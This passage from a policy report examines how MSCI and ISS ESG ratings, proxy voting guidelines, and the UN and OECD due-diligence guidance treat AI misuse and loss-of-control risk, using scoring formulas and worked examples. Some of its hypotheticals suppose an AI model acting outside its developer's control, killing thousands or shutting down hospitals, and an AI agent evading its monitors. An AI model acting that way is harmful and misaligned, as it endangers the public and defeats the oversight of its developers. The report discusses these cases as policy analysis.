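None of these indicators mentions AI, though MSCI describes the list as representative rather than complete. Some still affect AI developers. For example, a company that trained a model on personal data scraped from other people's websites would have trouble claiming that it collects no personal data from third parties. But that indicator is not among the ten in the February illustration, whose weights add up to 100%, so it may no longer count. The consent indicator covers passing data to third parties, so a company that trained its own model on its customers' messages without sharing them could still earn full marks on it.

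The security indicators have some value against misuse, because a developer with certified, audited systems is less likely to have its model stolen by people who could remove its safeguards. But the same developer could score 10 out of 10 for practices while selling the model to any buyer.

Exposure depends on personal data too. MSCI multiplied a business score by a company score, which was 1 if the company collected personal data and 0.5 if it did not. It then adjusted the result by up to 50% either way for the countries where the company operates. A business score of 8 for a company that collects data, with a country score of 6, gives:

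8 × 1 × (1 + 0.1 × (6 − 5)) = 8.8

A company's business score depends partly on how often companies in its industry suffer data breaches and what each stolen record costs them. If criminals used an AI model to steal data from hospitals, the breach figures for hospitals would rise, and eventually so would the hospitals' exposure. The AI developer's business score would stay the same unless software companies were breached too. Its country score could rise a little, because that score depends partly on the total number of breaches recorded in a country across all industries.

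The February slides show product quality indicators such as certification to a safety standard, product testing capacity, staff training on quality, supplier training, responsible marketing policies, and contingency plans to keep products reliable and safe. These would suit a manufacturer, such as a maker of car seats. An AI developer could perhaps present its tests for dangerous abilities as product testing, but whether it earned points would depend on how MSCI interpreted "product".

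MSCI's governance score draws on ownership, the make-up of the board and its committees, pay, and company policies. In the 2024 methodology, these inputs do not include AI. A company with an independent, sensibly paid board could therefore score just as well even if that board had never discussed the company's most dangerous AI model.

### How an AI incident affects the score

Misuse or loss of control enters a rating mainly through controversies, which arise only once someone has reported harm or misconduct. According to its controversies methodology, MSCI (2026) relies on public sources and does not check whether the allegations are true. An incident that a developer discovered and kept quiet would not count.

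MSCI sorts cases into 28 themes, including privacy and data security, product safety, civil liberties, and customer relations. The customer relations theme covers discriminatory access to services, so a biased lending algorithm could lead to a case even though no key issue mentions bias. For each case, MSCI decides how severe the harm is, whether the company's role is direct or indirect, and whether the matter is ongoing, partially concluded or concluded. Together these give a score from 0 (worst) to 9. A company with no cases scores 10.

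Severity combines the nature of the harm with its scale. Deaths fall in the top category for nature, "very serious", while harm that is only expected generally falls in the bottom one, "minimal". The top category for scale starts at 1,000 people affected. The table applies these rules to a hypothetical model that could kill, or does kill, 2,000 people.

| Event | Severity | Role and status | Score | Flag |
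|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists warn that the model could cause such a disaster | Moderate at most | Direct, ongoing | 4 or better | Yellow or green |
| Terrorists use the model to carry it out | Very severe | Indirect, ongoing | 1 | Orange |
| The model acts outside its developer's control and causes it | Very severe | Direct, ongoing | 0 | Red |
| The developer settles every claim over the loss of control and criticism stops | Very severe | Direct, concluded | 2 | Yellow |
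| A year after that, with no new criticism | Archived | None | 10 | Green |

A company scores better if terrorists misuse its product than if the product causes an accident, because MSCI usually treats misuse by third parties as indirect involvement. MSCI also classes a company's role as indirect while that role is uncertain and under investigation, as it probably would be in the first months after any serious AI incident. If a developer covered up the event, obstructed an investigation or punished staff for speaking out, MSCI would rate the case one level more severe.

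The scale has no category above 1,000 people, so an attack that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 200 million would get the same severity, score and flag. Before any attack, MSCI classes both risks as minimal harm, even though the difference in size is the main reason to treat them differently.

MSCI also uses the flags to screen companies against international norms, including the UN Guiding Principles. A red flag fails a company on a screen and an orange flag puts it on a watch list, but only if the norm covers the theme of the case. Privacy and product safety cases count for the OECD guidelines but not for the UN Guiding Principles. If MSCI filed a series of hacks by an AI system under privacy and data security alone, the company would still pass the UN screen, even with a red flag. MSCI says that passing a screen does not mean that a company follows the norm.

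### What version 5.0 changed

Version 5.0 changed how these cases affect the letter rating. According to the model history, the points that MSCI deducts now reflect each controversy's severity and status and the company's role in it. In answers to clients' questions, MSCI (2025) listed "reduced impact of indirect and concluded controversies" among the planned changes.

For AI, this means misuse will tend to lower a developer's rating less than it used to, while a loss of control will keep its full weight for as long as the case is open. The lighter treatment of indirect involvement makes sense for most products, because a company that sells kitchen knives cannot monitor how each one is used. It makes less sense for an AI model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can see what customers ask for, refuse requests and close accounts. MSCI defines a company's role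 by how much control it has over preventing or mitigating the harm, and its methodology describes misuse as only "usually" indirect, so an analyst could justify calling some cases direct.

MSCI gives less weight to concluded controversies, and a case can conclude without the company doing anything. If criticism stops, MSCI may close a moderate case after one year, a severe one after two and a very severe one after three. A safety failure at an AI company could easily leave the news within a year while the model or its successor was still in use.

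The other changes mostly concern numbers that companies already publish. MSCI standardised how it scores performance on ten key issues, including carbon emissions, water stress, and product safety and quality. It also introduced a common framework for environmental targets, revised its indicators and gave each a weight. In its February slides, MSCI advertises more than 200 new data points, including a commitment to pay a living wage and programmes to reduce water use. The same slides present AI as a way for MSCI to process company data faster. The official list of changes for version 5.0 has no item about companies' own use or development of AI.

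In MSCI's simulations, 37% of issuers changed grade, with 26 percentage points due to the new model and 11 to new data. Almost all of these issuers moved by a single letter. Weighted by market value, about 24% changed grade.

MSCI can also change a company's rating before its annual review. It now adds new data daily and recalculates scores weekly, and a large change can trigger a review of the letter rating. Each week, it updates the data of about 260 companies to reflect new controversies. A serious AI incident could therefore lower a company's rating within weeks. Small score changes near a boundary are less likely to change the rating, because a company now keeps its letter until its score passes the threshold by 0.1. An AAA company, for example, stays at AAA until its score drops below 8.471.

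### Rating against peers

The rescaling in step 7 limits what a grade can say about a risk that a whole industry shares. Take the invented company again, with its weighted average of 5.70 and benchmarks of 3.4 and 6.4. Suppose that every company in the industry adopts the same unreliable AI agents, and that MSCI responds by taking one point off everyone's average. Once it has updated the benchmarks, the calculation becomes:

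(4.70 − 2.4) ÷ (5.4 − 2.4) × 10 = 7.67

The company is still rated AA, as is every other company that was AA before, although all of them are more dangerous. If MSCI lowered the scores before the benchmarks, ratings would fall temporarily, because a score of 4.70 measured against the old benchmarks gives 4.33, or BBB. The model history suggests that the delay could be short. Besides its regular updates, MSCI made interim changes to the benchmarks for internet companies three times between March 2022 and July 2024, and to those for chipmakers four times between March 2022 and July 2025.

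MSCI states in its methodology that its grades "are not absolute" and should be read relative to a company's industry peers. Many investors want relative grades, because a fund that must hold some technology shares needs to know which technology companies are better run. A scale that put every oil company below every software company would not help it much. The grades mislead people who read them as a measure of safety, because an AAA software company may do more harm than a CCC furniture maker.

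For the most dangerous risks, those of advanced models, the lack of a key issue is a bigger problem than peer comparison. The benchmarks are generally near the 5th and 95th percentiles of the peer group, so a handful of companies cannot shift them much. If MSCI had a key issue that scored the few developers of advanced models badly, those developers would fall behind the rest of the industry and stay there. Peer comparison would still cancel out a risk that the whole industry shares, even if that risk had its own key issue.

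### Disagreement among agencies

An investor who finds MSCI's treatment of AI inadequate could buy ratings from another agency, but agencies often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies, including MSCI. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

The study sorted the agencies' categories into a common list and divided the disagreement into three sources:

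- Measurement, meaning that agencies assess the same subject with different indicators, accounted for 56%.
- Scope, meaning that one agency covers a subject and another leaves it out, accounted for 38%.
- Weight, meaning that agencies agree on the subjects but not on their importance, accounted for 6%.

Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency's overall view of a company seemed to influence its scores on individual subjects. A company with a good reputation would tend to score well even on subjects where the agency had little information.

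The AI question is currently mostly about scope, because MSCI has no AI issue and other agencies may or may not have one. If every agency added one, measurement would become the larger problem. One agency might count published safety policies, another past incidents and a third the results of independent tests. A developer with excellent policies and a bad record of incidents would do well with the first and badly with the second. AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement like the tonnes of carbon dioxide used for emissions.

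### The dispute over MSCI's committee

*The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*, a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper by Florian Berg and three co-authors, questions whether MSCI always follows its own model. It tries to reconstruct MSCI's scores from 2014 to 2022 and identify those that the internal committee changed. It contends that the committee overrode changes the model would have made, and suggests that it did so to stay in line with competitors' ratings and to spare investors the cost of trading shares whenever a letter rating changed. As evidence, it cites "bunching", an unusually large number of companies with scores close to the boundary between two letter ratings.

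In a May blog post, MSCI (2026) rejected the claims. It said that the researchers could not fully replicate its scoring and had ignored a 2020 change in method, and that its analysts have no access to competitors' scores. It also said that the committee acts only in limited, defined cases and that clients can see the scores before any adjustment. At least 25% of its ratings change each year, which it considers inconsistent with systematic suppression. MSCI cited peer-reviewed research that found its ratings among the least correlated with those of other agencies as further evidence that it does not copy them.

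MSCI's point about replication is serious, because the paper's method depends on knowing what the model would have produced. MSCI's other evidence is weaker. The blog post shows that the scores of 9,052 issuers had no systematic bunching in April 2026, but the paper covers 2014 to 2022, and MSCI acknowledges that "where historical patterns occurred" it addressed them by updating its method. The share of ratings that change each year doesn't show how many more would have changed without the committee. Low correlation with other agencies' ratings counts against wholesale copying, though an agency could still adjust a few borderline ratings towards the consensus.

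The dispute matters for AI incidents. If the paper is right, the committee could have softened a downgrade that would have forced funds to sell a large technology company, and a reader of the methodology would not have predicted it. If MSCI is right, clients can check whether that happened by comparing the scores from before and after any committee adjustment, but the public cannot because it sees only the letter rating.

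## ISS's ratings, governance scores and voting policies

ISS sells three products that deal with AI in different ways. The Corporate Rating grades a company's environmental, social and governance performance from D- to A+. The Governance QualityScore ranks its corporate governance from 1 to 10 against other companies in its region. ISS uses the voting policies to decide what advice to give shareholders before annual meetings.

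ISS's ratings, governance scores and voting policies all come from ISS STOXX, a group majority-owned by the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse. The voting policies help determine the governance score, called QualityScore, which has supplied part of the Corporate Rating since 2026.

### How the Corporate Rating works

ISS STOXX sorts companies into 73 industries. It assesses each company on about 100 indicators from a pool of about 700, according to its *Corporate Rating Methodology & Research Process* (2026). Slightly more than half of a company's indicators apply to every industry. Analysts grade each indicator from 1 (D-) to 4 (A+) against a fixed expectation, and the company's rating is the weighted average of these grades. Each letter grade covers 0.25 points, so a company that averages 2.60 gets a B-.

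Many grades combine the quality of a practice with its reach. For example, if a company's data protection programme earns a 4 for quality but a 2 for reach because it covers only 40% of employees, the indicator grade is (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.

A company that publishes nothing relevant to an indicator usually gets a 1, and it earns no points for having no controversies. Nondisclosure, which the SASB standards often allow, therefore lowers an ISS grade. This would give AI developers a strong reason to describe their safety work if an indicator covered it. ISS STOXX also accepts internal documents, so a developer could submit test results it didn't want to publish.

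Because the expectations are fixed, a danger that spread through a whole industry would lower every company's grade and keep it down, provided the indicators captured the danger. MSCI's peer comparison prevents such an industry-wide drop in grades. Investors who want to compare a company with its peers can use a separate decile rank, which ISS STOXX's *Corporate Rating* describes as a complement to the absolute grade. The rating also applies double materiality, so in principle it can account for harm to people who own no shares in the company.

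### Where AI appears in the Corporate Rating

For each industry, ISS STOXX picks a few key issues, which generally carry 50% to 80% of the weight, and sets the performance threshold companies must meet to be labeled "Prime". The table lists the key issues and thresholds for the industries closest to AI.

| Industry | Prime threshold | Key issues |
|---|---|---|
| Software & Diversified IT Services | C (2.00) | Products with social and environmental benefits; job security and wellbeing; data protection and information security; customer protection and reliable service; energy management of data centres |
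| Interactive Media & Online Consumer Services | C+ (2.25) | Customer protection, responsible marketing and digital inclusion; labour standards; data protection and information security; business ethics; energy and water |
| Semiconductors | C+ (2.25) | Labour standards; resource-conserving production; hazardous substances; responsible sourcing of raw materials |

None of the 73 industries has a key issue about AI. The methodology mentions AI only in its description of the software industry, which lists "AI-technology software" among the products these companies sell. None of the published examples of indicators covers algorithms, but the methodology doesn't list all 700, so there could be one under product safety or data privacy.

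The software threshold is the lowest that ISS STOXX uses. ISS STOXX sets higher thresholds for industries with greater risks and impacts; an oil producer, for example, needs a B- (2.50). A developer of advanced models that counts as a software company can therefore earn Prime status with the same grade as a property company. ISS STOXX can give unusual companies a different threshold from the rest of their industry, but its published example is a lower threshold for metal recyclers, because they pollute less than other metal producers.

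If a business line brings in less than 20% of a company's revenue but is much riskier than the rest, ISS STOXX adds indicators for it. An insurer that also stores natural gas, for instance, has to answer questions about pipeline safety and emergency response. This rule would suit AI well because, unlike MSCI's weighting by revenue, it could bring a dangerous but low-earning AI model into the rating. It would only work if ISS STOXX had suitable indicators for AI, as it already did for gas storage.

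The rating's measure of product impact is less promising. ISS STOXX estimates what share of a company's sales comes from products that help or hinder 15 social and environmental objectives based on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This works for tobacco, where nearly every sale does some harm. But if 99.9% of an AI model's customers use it for ordinary office work and one customer uses it to plan an attack on a power grid, the sales figures will hardly reflect the attack.

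### How an AI incident changes the grade

As with MSCI, misuse and loss of control are most likely to affect the Corporate Rating after an incident. ISS STOXX's researchers look for alleged or verified breaches of standards such as the UN Guiding Principles, and class each case as potential, moderate, severe or very severe. Their work also helps funds screen companies against international norms.

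The published deductions are 20%, 50% and 80% of a topic's grade for the last three levels, and none for a potential case. In effect, the controversy counts as a grade of 1 with that weight. A severe case would lower a perfect 4 to (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 1) = 2.50.

ISS STOXX uses smaller deductions of 5%, 10% and 20% for some topics, including the one covering product safety and data privacy. It reasons that controversies on these topics may concern the subject in general rather than the practices it has graded, so a full deduction would distort the overall rating. Human rights controversies fall under a different topic, "Society", and get the full deduction. The right-hand column shows the results of the same formula with the smaller percentages.

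| Severity | Case filed under human rights | Case filed under product safety or data privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | 4.00 (A+) | 4.00 (A+) |
| Moderate | 3.40 (A-) | 3.85 (A+) |
| Severe | 2.50 (B-) | 3.70 (A) |
| Very severe | 1.60 (D+) | 3.40 (A-) |

The choice of topic therefore matters a lot. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and shuts down several hospitals, and ISS STOXX files the case as a very severe product safety failure. If that topic carried 30% of the rating, the company's overall grade would drop by 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, less than one letter. The milder deduction makes sense for a faulty appliance but looks too small for a disaster. However, ISS STOXX analysts can adjust the weightings for particular companies or industries.

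A warning would affect the grade even less. If scientists showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody had yet used it that way, researchers would probably class the case as potential, and the grade would not change.

### The AI questions in the Governance QualityScore

ISS STOXX's *Governance QualityScore* describes a rating that covers board structure, pay, shareholder rights, and audit and risk oversight. ISS draws on a library of more than 300 factors and uses up to 209 for any one company, depending on the region. It ranks companies by tenths within their region, from 1 for the lowest governance risk to 10 for the highest. ISS uses only what companies disclose and makes no estimates.

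On 29 October 2025, ISS STOXX (2025) announced new factors on AI. Ervine (2025), in *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore*, lists the three questions for the US market:

- whether the board oversees AI (Q468)
- how many directors have AI skills (Q469)
- whether the company has policies and procedures for developing, deploying and monitoring AI (Q470)

These questions go further than the SASB software standard or MSCI's key issues because they name AI. They cover who is responsible for AI and whether rules exist, but not which dangers the rules should prevent. The announcement does not give the number of points for each answer. It refers readers to another document for the date when each factor will start to count, which implies that ISS can collect an answer before scoring it. ISS STOXX's method summary, updated in March 2026, does not mention AI.

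The answers can now reach the Corporate Rating too, but only faintly. ISS STOXX converts the QualityScore's underlying points, not its ranks, into a grade from 1 to 4 for each of the four areas. For software companies, corporate governance carries 10% of the rating. Suppose that each area has a quarter of that weight (the real split varies by region), and that the AI answers alone somehow lifted one area from the worst grade to the best:

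0.10 × 0.25 × (4 − 1) = 0.075

Even this impossible case would move the rating by less than a third of a letter.

The QualityScore itself is a rank, so it would hardly change if every American company set up an AI committee.

### What ISS's data show about boards

ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) analysed the answers from 3,048 American companies in January 2026. Of these, 245 (8%) disclosed that their board oversaw AI, 275 (9%) disclosed AI policies, and 481 (16%) had at least one director with AI skills. At least 206 companies (481 − 275) therefore had a director with AI skills but no disclosed AI policy. The true number is probably higher, since some companies that disclosed a policy will have had no such director.

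Large companies look quite different. Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) used an ISS dataset from June 2026 to count skilled non-executive directors in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

- 32% of companies had none
- 44% had one or two
- 24% had three or more

About two thirds of these companies had at least one skilled director. The two sets of figures can both be right. If 68% of the S&P 500 also had a skilled director in January, those companies would make up about 340 of the 481 that ISS found. The other 141 would be among some 2,550 smaller companies, or about 6% of them. Companies may also have disclosed more by June.

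Other technical skills are far more common than AI skills. Among S&P 500 companies, 80% had three or more directors with information security skills and 96% had three or more with technology skills. Information technology had the highest share of companies with three or more directors skilled in AI, at 34%. No energy companies reached this level, and only 15% did in communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta. The sector figure doesn't show whether either of those two companies did.

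ISS defines AI skills fairly loosely. A director gets the label if the company's disclosures show previous experience in AI, machine learning or a related topic. The definition sets no minimum level of expertise and does not mention safety. Of the directors with the label, 62% joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, almost the same share as among all directors (63%), so boards do not seem to have recruited AI experts in large numbers. Many of these directors probably gained their experience with older systems, work on AI elsewhere now, or belong to companies that have started to mention AI in directors' biographies.

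A low count can also reflect poor disclosure. Morgan Stanley surveyed 200 executives involved in AI governance at companies around the world, and 46% said their board or executive committee already had a defined remit for AI, compared with 8% in ISS's data. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the survey covered different companies, included executive committees and questioned people who work on AI governance. But some boards surely oversee AI without disclosing it.

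### Whether the counts say anything about misuse or loss of control

The counts have some value. A director who has worked with machine learning is more likely to ask what a model can access and who can switch it off. If a committee has a written remit, managers know where to take alarming test results, and after an incident shareholders can tell which directors were responsible. The question on policies is the most relevant to serious risks, because a company that monitors its AI systems after release could notice criminals using them or a system exceeding its permissions.

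However, a developer of advanced models and a supermarket with a customer-service chatbot answer the same three questions, and the supermarket may well score better. The developer could have a committee, four skilled directors and a written policy, and still release a model without checking whether it could help people make a pathogen. Under ISS's definition, a director who once used machine learning to target advertisements would probably count as much as one who spent ten years testing models for dangerous behaviour.

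AI experience may not make directors more cautious. Morgan Stanley found that directors with AI skills were spread fairly evenly across the audit, nominating and pay committees, whereas those with information security skills were almost twice as likely to sit on the audit committee, which usually oversees risk. This suggests that boards see AI as more than a risk to manage. That may be sensible for a retailer that wants to use AI well, but at an AI company, a director who has built a career on deploying the technology might push for a faster release. Neither ISS nor Morgan Stanley compares its counts with companies' records of AI incidents, so their figures don't show whether companies with AI-skilled boards have fewer incidents.

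The survey suggests what managers are likely to tell boards. Of the 200 executives, 90% considered data risks (privacy, cybersecurity and discrimination) material to their company's use of AI, and 56% ranked them first. When Morgan Stanley asked what the top risk would be in two to three years, only 2% chose improper use and 8% chose oversight of decisions made by AI systems. Only 27% had a structured process fully in place for finding unintended or emergent risks. These priorities are understandable because most of the companies use AI rather than build it, but the QualityScore questions also seem designed for such companies. In its own article, ISS mentions algorithmic bias and data privacy as the risks that AI policies should help investors assess.

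ISS could learn more about misuse and loss of control by asking developers a few narrower questions:

- whether the board sees the results of tests for dangerous abilities before a release
- which directors or committee can stop a release, and whether they ever have
- which outside systems the company's models can act on without human approval
- how quickly the company can shut a model down, and when it last practised doing so

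A developer could answer most of these in a paragraph each. But the QualityScore relies on disclosed data, so ISS would first need developers to publish the answers. They might do so if a question were worth enough points, since companies already use the annual verification period to correct their data before ISS publishes new scores.

### The voting policies

ISS revises its main voting rules, the benchmark policy, every year. Mayer Brown's *ISS Announces 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2025) describes how ISS consults investors, companies and other organisations and then writes guidelines based on four principles: accountability, stewardship, independence and transparency. ISS announced the 2026 rules in November 2025 for shareholder meetings from 1 February 2026. Analysts apply the rules to each ballot and recommend a vote. Clients who prefer a different approach can use one of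 ISS's specialist policies, such as those on sustainability and climate, or write their own.

Many of ISS's reasons for opposing directors concern shareholder rights. Weil's *ISS Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart August 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that goes public with a classified board, where only some directors face election each year, or with rules that require a supermajority to amend its bylaws. ISS recommends votes against the board at the first annual meeting and considers directors case by case after that, until the company removes the provision or sets it to expire within seven years. ISS would oppose the board of an AI developer that went public with such a provision, however safely the company ran its models.

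ISS's benchmark policy covers AI mainly through a general clause in its US guidelines, which has long allowed ISS to oppose directors in extraordinary circumstances for material failures of risk oversight. A catastrophic AI accident would surely qualify, but ISS could apply the clause only after the accident had happened.

Before it wrote the 2026 rules, ISS asked investors and companies whether businesses that use AI should follow a global framework, such as the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, or the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. According to Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season*, 58% of investors thought this timely, while 84% of the other respondents, mostly on the company side, thought it premature. Because ISS consults its clients on its benchmark policy, it will tend to follow their opinions, so it is unlikely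 to demand precautions against catastrophic AI risk until many investors do. The general trend is not towards new demands either. Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) reports that ISS significantly changed its approach to environmental and social proposals, citing changes in investor sentiment and low support at meetings.

The specialist policies do name AI. ISS's *2026 Sustainability Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* and *2026 Climate Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* each have an entry headed "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" among the environmental and sustainability issues. That category suits one common type of shareholder proposal, which ISS says concerns the energy use, cost and climate impact of data centres. It suits misuse and loss of control less well. These policies apply only to clients who have chosen them, while the benchmark policy applies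 to everyone who follows ISS's standard advice.

The AI questions in the QualityScore do not determine ISS's voting recommendations. Cooley's *Updates to ISS Governance QualityScore and Special Data Verification Period Open* (2018) explained that the score has no effect on recommendations, although many of its factors overlap with the voting policies. ISS's *Governance QualityScore* page lists "Inform Proxy Voting Decisions" among the score's uses, so a fund could still use it in deciding to vote against the chair of any board that discloses no oversight of AI.

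Glass Lewis, the other large proxy adviser, tied AI to its voting advice more directly than ISS when it added a section on AI to its 2025 US guidelines. It expects boards to understand and reduce any material risks from the AI that their companies use or develop, and companies to disclose how directors oversee it. It generally does not base its recommendations on how well a company meets these expectations unless there has been a material incident. If poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders, it looks at which directors were responsible and how the board responded, and may recommend voting against them. Because the policy requires harm to shareholders, it might not lead to votes against directors after an attack that hurt only the public. ISS asks about AI oversight before any harm occurs, but uses the answers only in a score.

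## Human-rights due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles

MSCI and ISS STOXX use the UN Guiding Principles mainly to judge a company after someone has accused it of harm, but most of a company's responsibilities under the Principles apply beforehand. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) sets out 31 principles with commentary, which the Harvard professor John Ruggie developed as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy.

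A company's responsibility covers all internationally recognised human rights. At a minimum, these are the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and the two covenants that put it into treaty form) and the core labour conventions. They include the rights to life, privacy, equal treatment and free expression.

### What a company should do

A company starts with a public policy statement, which should be approved at its most senior level under Principle 16. The statement should also shape how the company runs, and the commentary's examples are staff incentives, purchasing and lobbying. An AI developer that promised to respect human rights while paying its managers bonuses for early releases would therefore need to explain how those bonuses fit its promise.

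Due diligence follows, and Principle 17 describes it as a continuing process with four parts:

1. The company assesses its actual and potential harms (Principle 18). It does this before a new activity, before major decisions such as a product launch, and periodically afterwards. It consults the people who might suffer the harm or, where that isn't possible, independent experts.
2. It acts on what it finds (Principle 19). Someone with enough authority takes responsibility, and the budget has to allow for a response.
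3. It tracks whether the response works (Principle 20), using figures, written accounts and feedback from the people affected.
4. It communicates what it has done (Principle 21). A company whose business poses risks of severe harm should report formally, in enough detail for others to judge whether its response is adequate.

Companies may run this process inside their ordinary risk management, as long as it covers risks to other people as well as to the company. The $30 trillion of damage to everyone else in the earlier invented example would therefore count in full.

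Under Principle 14, even a small company should take measures that match the severity of the harm it can do, whereas MSCI's weights can reduce a dangerous product's effect on a rating if the product earns little revenue. Under the commentary to Principle 11, good works do not offset a failure to respect rights, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to the diseases that its other models help to cure.

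### Causing, contributing and being linked

How much a company must do depends on its part in the harm and on its leverage, meaning its power to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a guide for generative AI from BSR, a non-profit consultancy that advises companies on human rights, calls the first factor attribution. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) uses the same three degrees of involvement as the Principles and gives an AI example of each.

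| Involvement | OECD example | What the company should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A developer trains a model on users' private data, and the model leaks the data in its answers | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributes to it | A developer sells workplace surveillance software without enough safeguards, and the buyer uses it to find and dismiss union organisers | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Yes |
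| Is directly linked to it | A developer buys labelled medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer from viewing them | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | No, though it may help |

Whether the seller contributed to the harm in the surveillance case depends on what it could have foreseen. The software's intended use was likely to harm workers, and the buyer had a bad record. In a variation, a university gets the same software for a productivity study and then secretly monitors its own staff with it. The OECD concludes that the developer did not contribute to that harm, because neither the stated use nor the customer gave reason for concern. A company's involvement can also deepen over time. The buyer of the medical images may come to contribute to the workers' suffering if it keeps ordering images and does nothing to help them.

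Remedy can mean an apology, compensation, medical care, or a guarantee that the harm won't happen again. The OECD says the aim is to restore people to the situation they would have been in without the harm. This is achievable for a lost job or a wrongly refused loan.

### Which harms come first

A company with many problems has to choose where to start. Principle 24 tells it to begin with the most severe harms, or with those that delay would make impossible to put right. Severity has three elements:

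- scale, the gravity of the harm
- scope, the number of people it reaches
- irremediable character, or how far anyone could restore the victims to their former position

The OECD illustrates scale with an AI system that determines the length of prison sentences, scope with a biased welfare system that cancels payments to thousands of families, and irremediable character with a chatbot that encourages a user to harm themselves. Severity is relative to the company's other harms, so it has no minimum threshold and no ceiling. Under Principle 24, a harm to 200 million people would therefore rank ahead of a similar harm to 2,000, unlike on MSCI's severity scale.

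Principle 24 does not mention likelihood. The United Nations interpretive guide treats severity as the predominant factor in human-rights risk, though probability may help a company decide which potential harms to address first. The OECD gives probability a larger role, defining the significance of a harm as a function of both likelihood and severity. The difference matters much more for rare disasters than for everyday harms.

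### The UN's work on generative AI

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the Principles to technology companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the project added a taxonomy of human-rights risks to its papers on generative AI, hoping to direct attention to "specific harms to people's dignity and equality".

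The taxonomy groups the risks by the right at stake: freedom from physical and psychological harm; equality before the law and protection from discrimination; property; privacy; freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion; freedom of expression and access to information; taking part in public affairs; work; the rights of the child; and culture, art and science.

The taxonomy has no headings for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They can come in only as causes of a listed harm, most obviously physical harm. This arrangement makes sense because human-rights law protects people from injury whatever the instrument, and a list organised by victim is less likely to go out of date than one organised by technology. But it gives a company little help in finding the danger. An engineer working through the taxonomy will think about discrimination at once because it has its own heading,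 but will consider a stolen model or an AI agent that evades its monitors only if those risks have already occurred to them.

More recent UN work has moved towards the companies that use AI. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025), a panel of independent experts, examined how states and businesses buy and deploy AI systems and how victims of abuses can obtain a remedy. Sanchez-Graells notes in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that its recommendations address organisations that procure AI rather than those that develop it. Buyers can test a recruitment tool for bias and refuse to use it, but they have far less influence over whether an advanced model can help someone make a weapon, because that depends mostly on decisions the developer made before the sale.

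### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

The OECD's guidance, released at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, comes closer to covering the dangerous risks. It is meant for companies that supply data, chips or money for AI, companies that develop or operate AI systems, and other companies that use them. It follows the UN Principles closely but arranges due diligence in six steps, starting with policy and ending with remedy.

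AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) calls the OECD's guidance "the most comprehensive AI risk management guidance available". AusNCP is the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for companies, so a favourable view is to be expected. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that lobbied for a stronger text, finds the guidance useful but regrets that the final version "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI".

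The criticism is accurate. The OECD chose what it calls a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the guidance would not become outdated, and it leaves each company to identify its own priorities. The guidance does list uses that other frameworks class as high-risk, taken from the EU's AI Act and a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries. Most of the entries are familiar from debates about fairness, such as exam marking, recruitment, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions, but the first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways in which AI can lower the barriers to developing or acquiring weapons. The list does not include cyberattacks carried out with an AI model.

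Misuse also appears in the practical advice. The OECD suggests that developers:

- check who their customers are, and refuse those who pose a significant risk of misuse
- limit how much a user can generate in a given time
- restrict particular capabilities or uses
- protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and watch for insider threats
- release a system in stages as evidence about its risks comes in

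None of the six steps mentions loss of control, but several of the measures would help against it. A developer should have ways to override or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. It should consider that two harmless AI systems can become harmful when they interact. If it isn't confident that it can train a safe model at the planned scale, it could train a smaller one first. Where severe harm is imminent or already happening, the OECD considers it important to stop development and deployment until the company can manage the risk.

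The OECD states that these examples are not a checklist, so a developer could ignore most of them and still claim to follow the guidance. The OECD also suggests weighing an AI system's benefits when choosing how to reduce a risk, which gives a company more discretion than the UN's rule against offsetting.

### An assessment in practice

Facebook's assessment of its effects on human rights in Myanmar is the best-known one published by a technology company. After August 2017, soldiers drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. Campaigners had complained for years about hatred spread against the Rohingya on Facebook. The company commissioned the assessment from BSR and published it in November 2018.

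BSR interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar, including some whom Facebook's actions could directly affect. It concluded that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence, and that the company had not done enough to prevent this before 2018. It recommended that Facebook enforce its content rules more strictly, prepare for the 2020 election, and adopt a separate human-rights policy. Facebook agreed that it should do more and adopted such a policy in 2021. BSR also argued that Facebook could not solve the problem alone because of Myanmar's laws and long-standing ethnic conflicts.

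The case partly supports the method. The assessment covered deaths and misuse by other people, which shows that human-rights due diligence can extend beyond privacy and bias. The company also paid for the assessment and published the resulting criticism. But the assessment came more than a year after the expulsions began. Principle 18 would put this process before a product launch. Here it happened only after outsiders had described the harm in detail and the victims were easy to find.

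### The case for covering catastrophic harm

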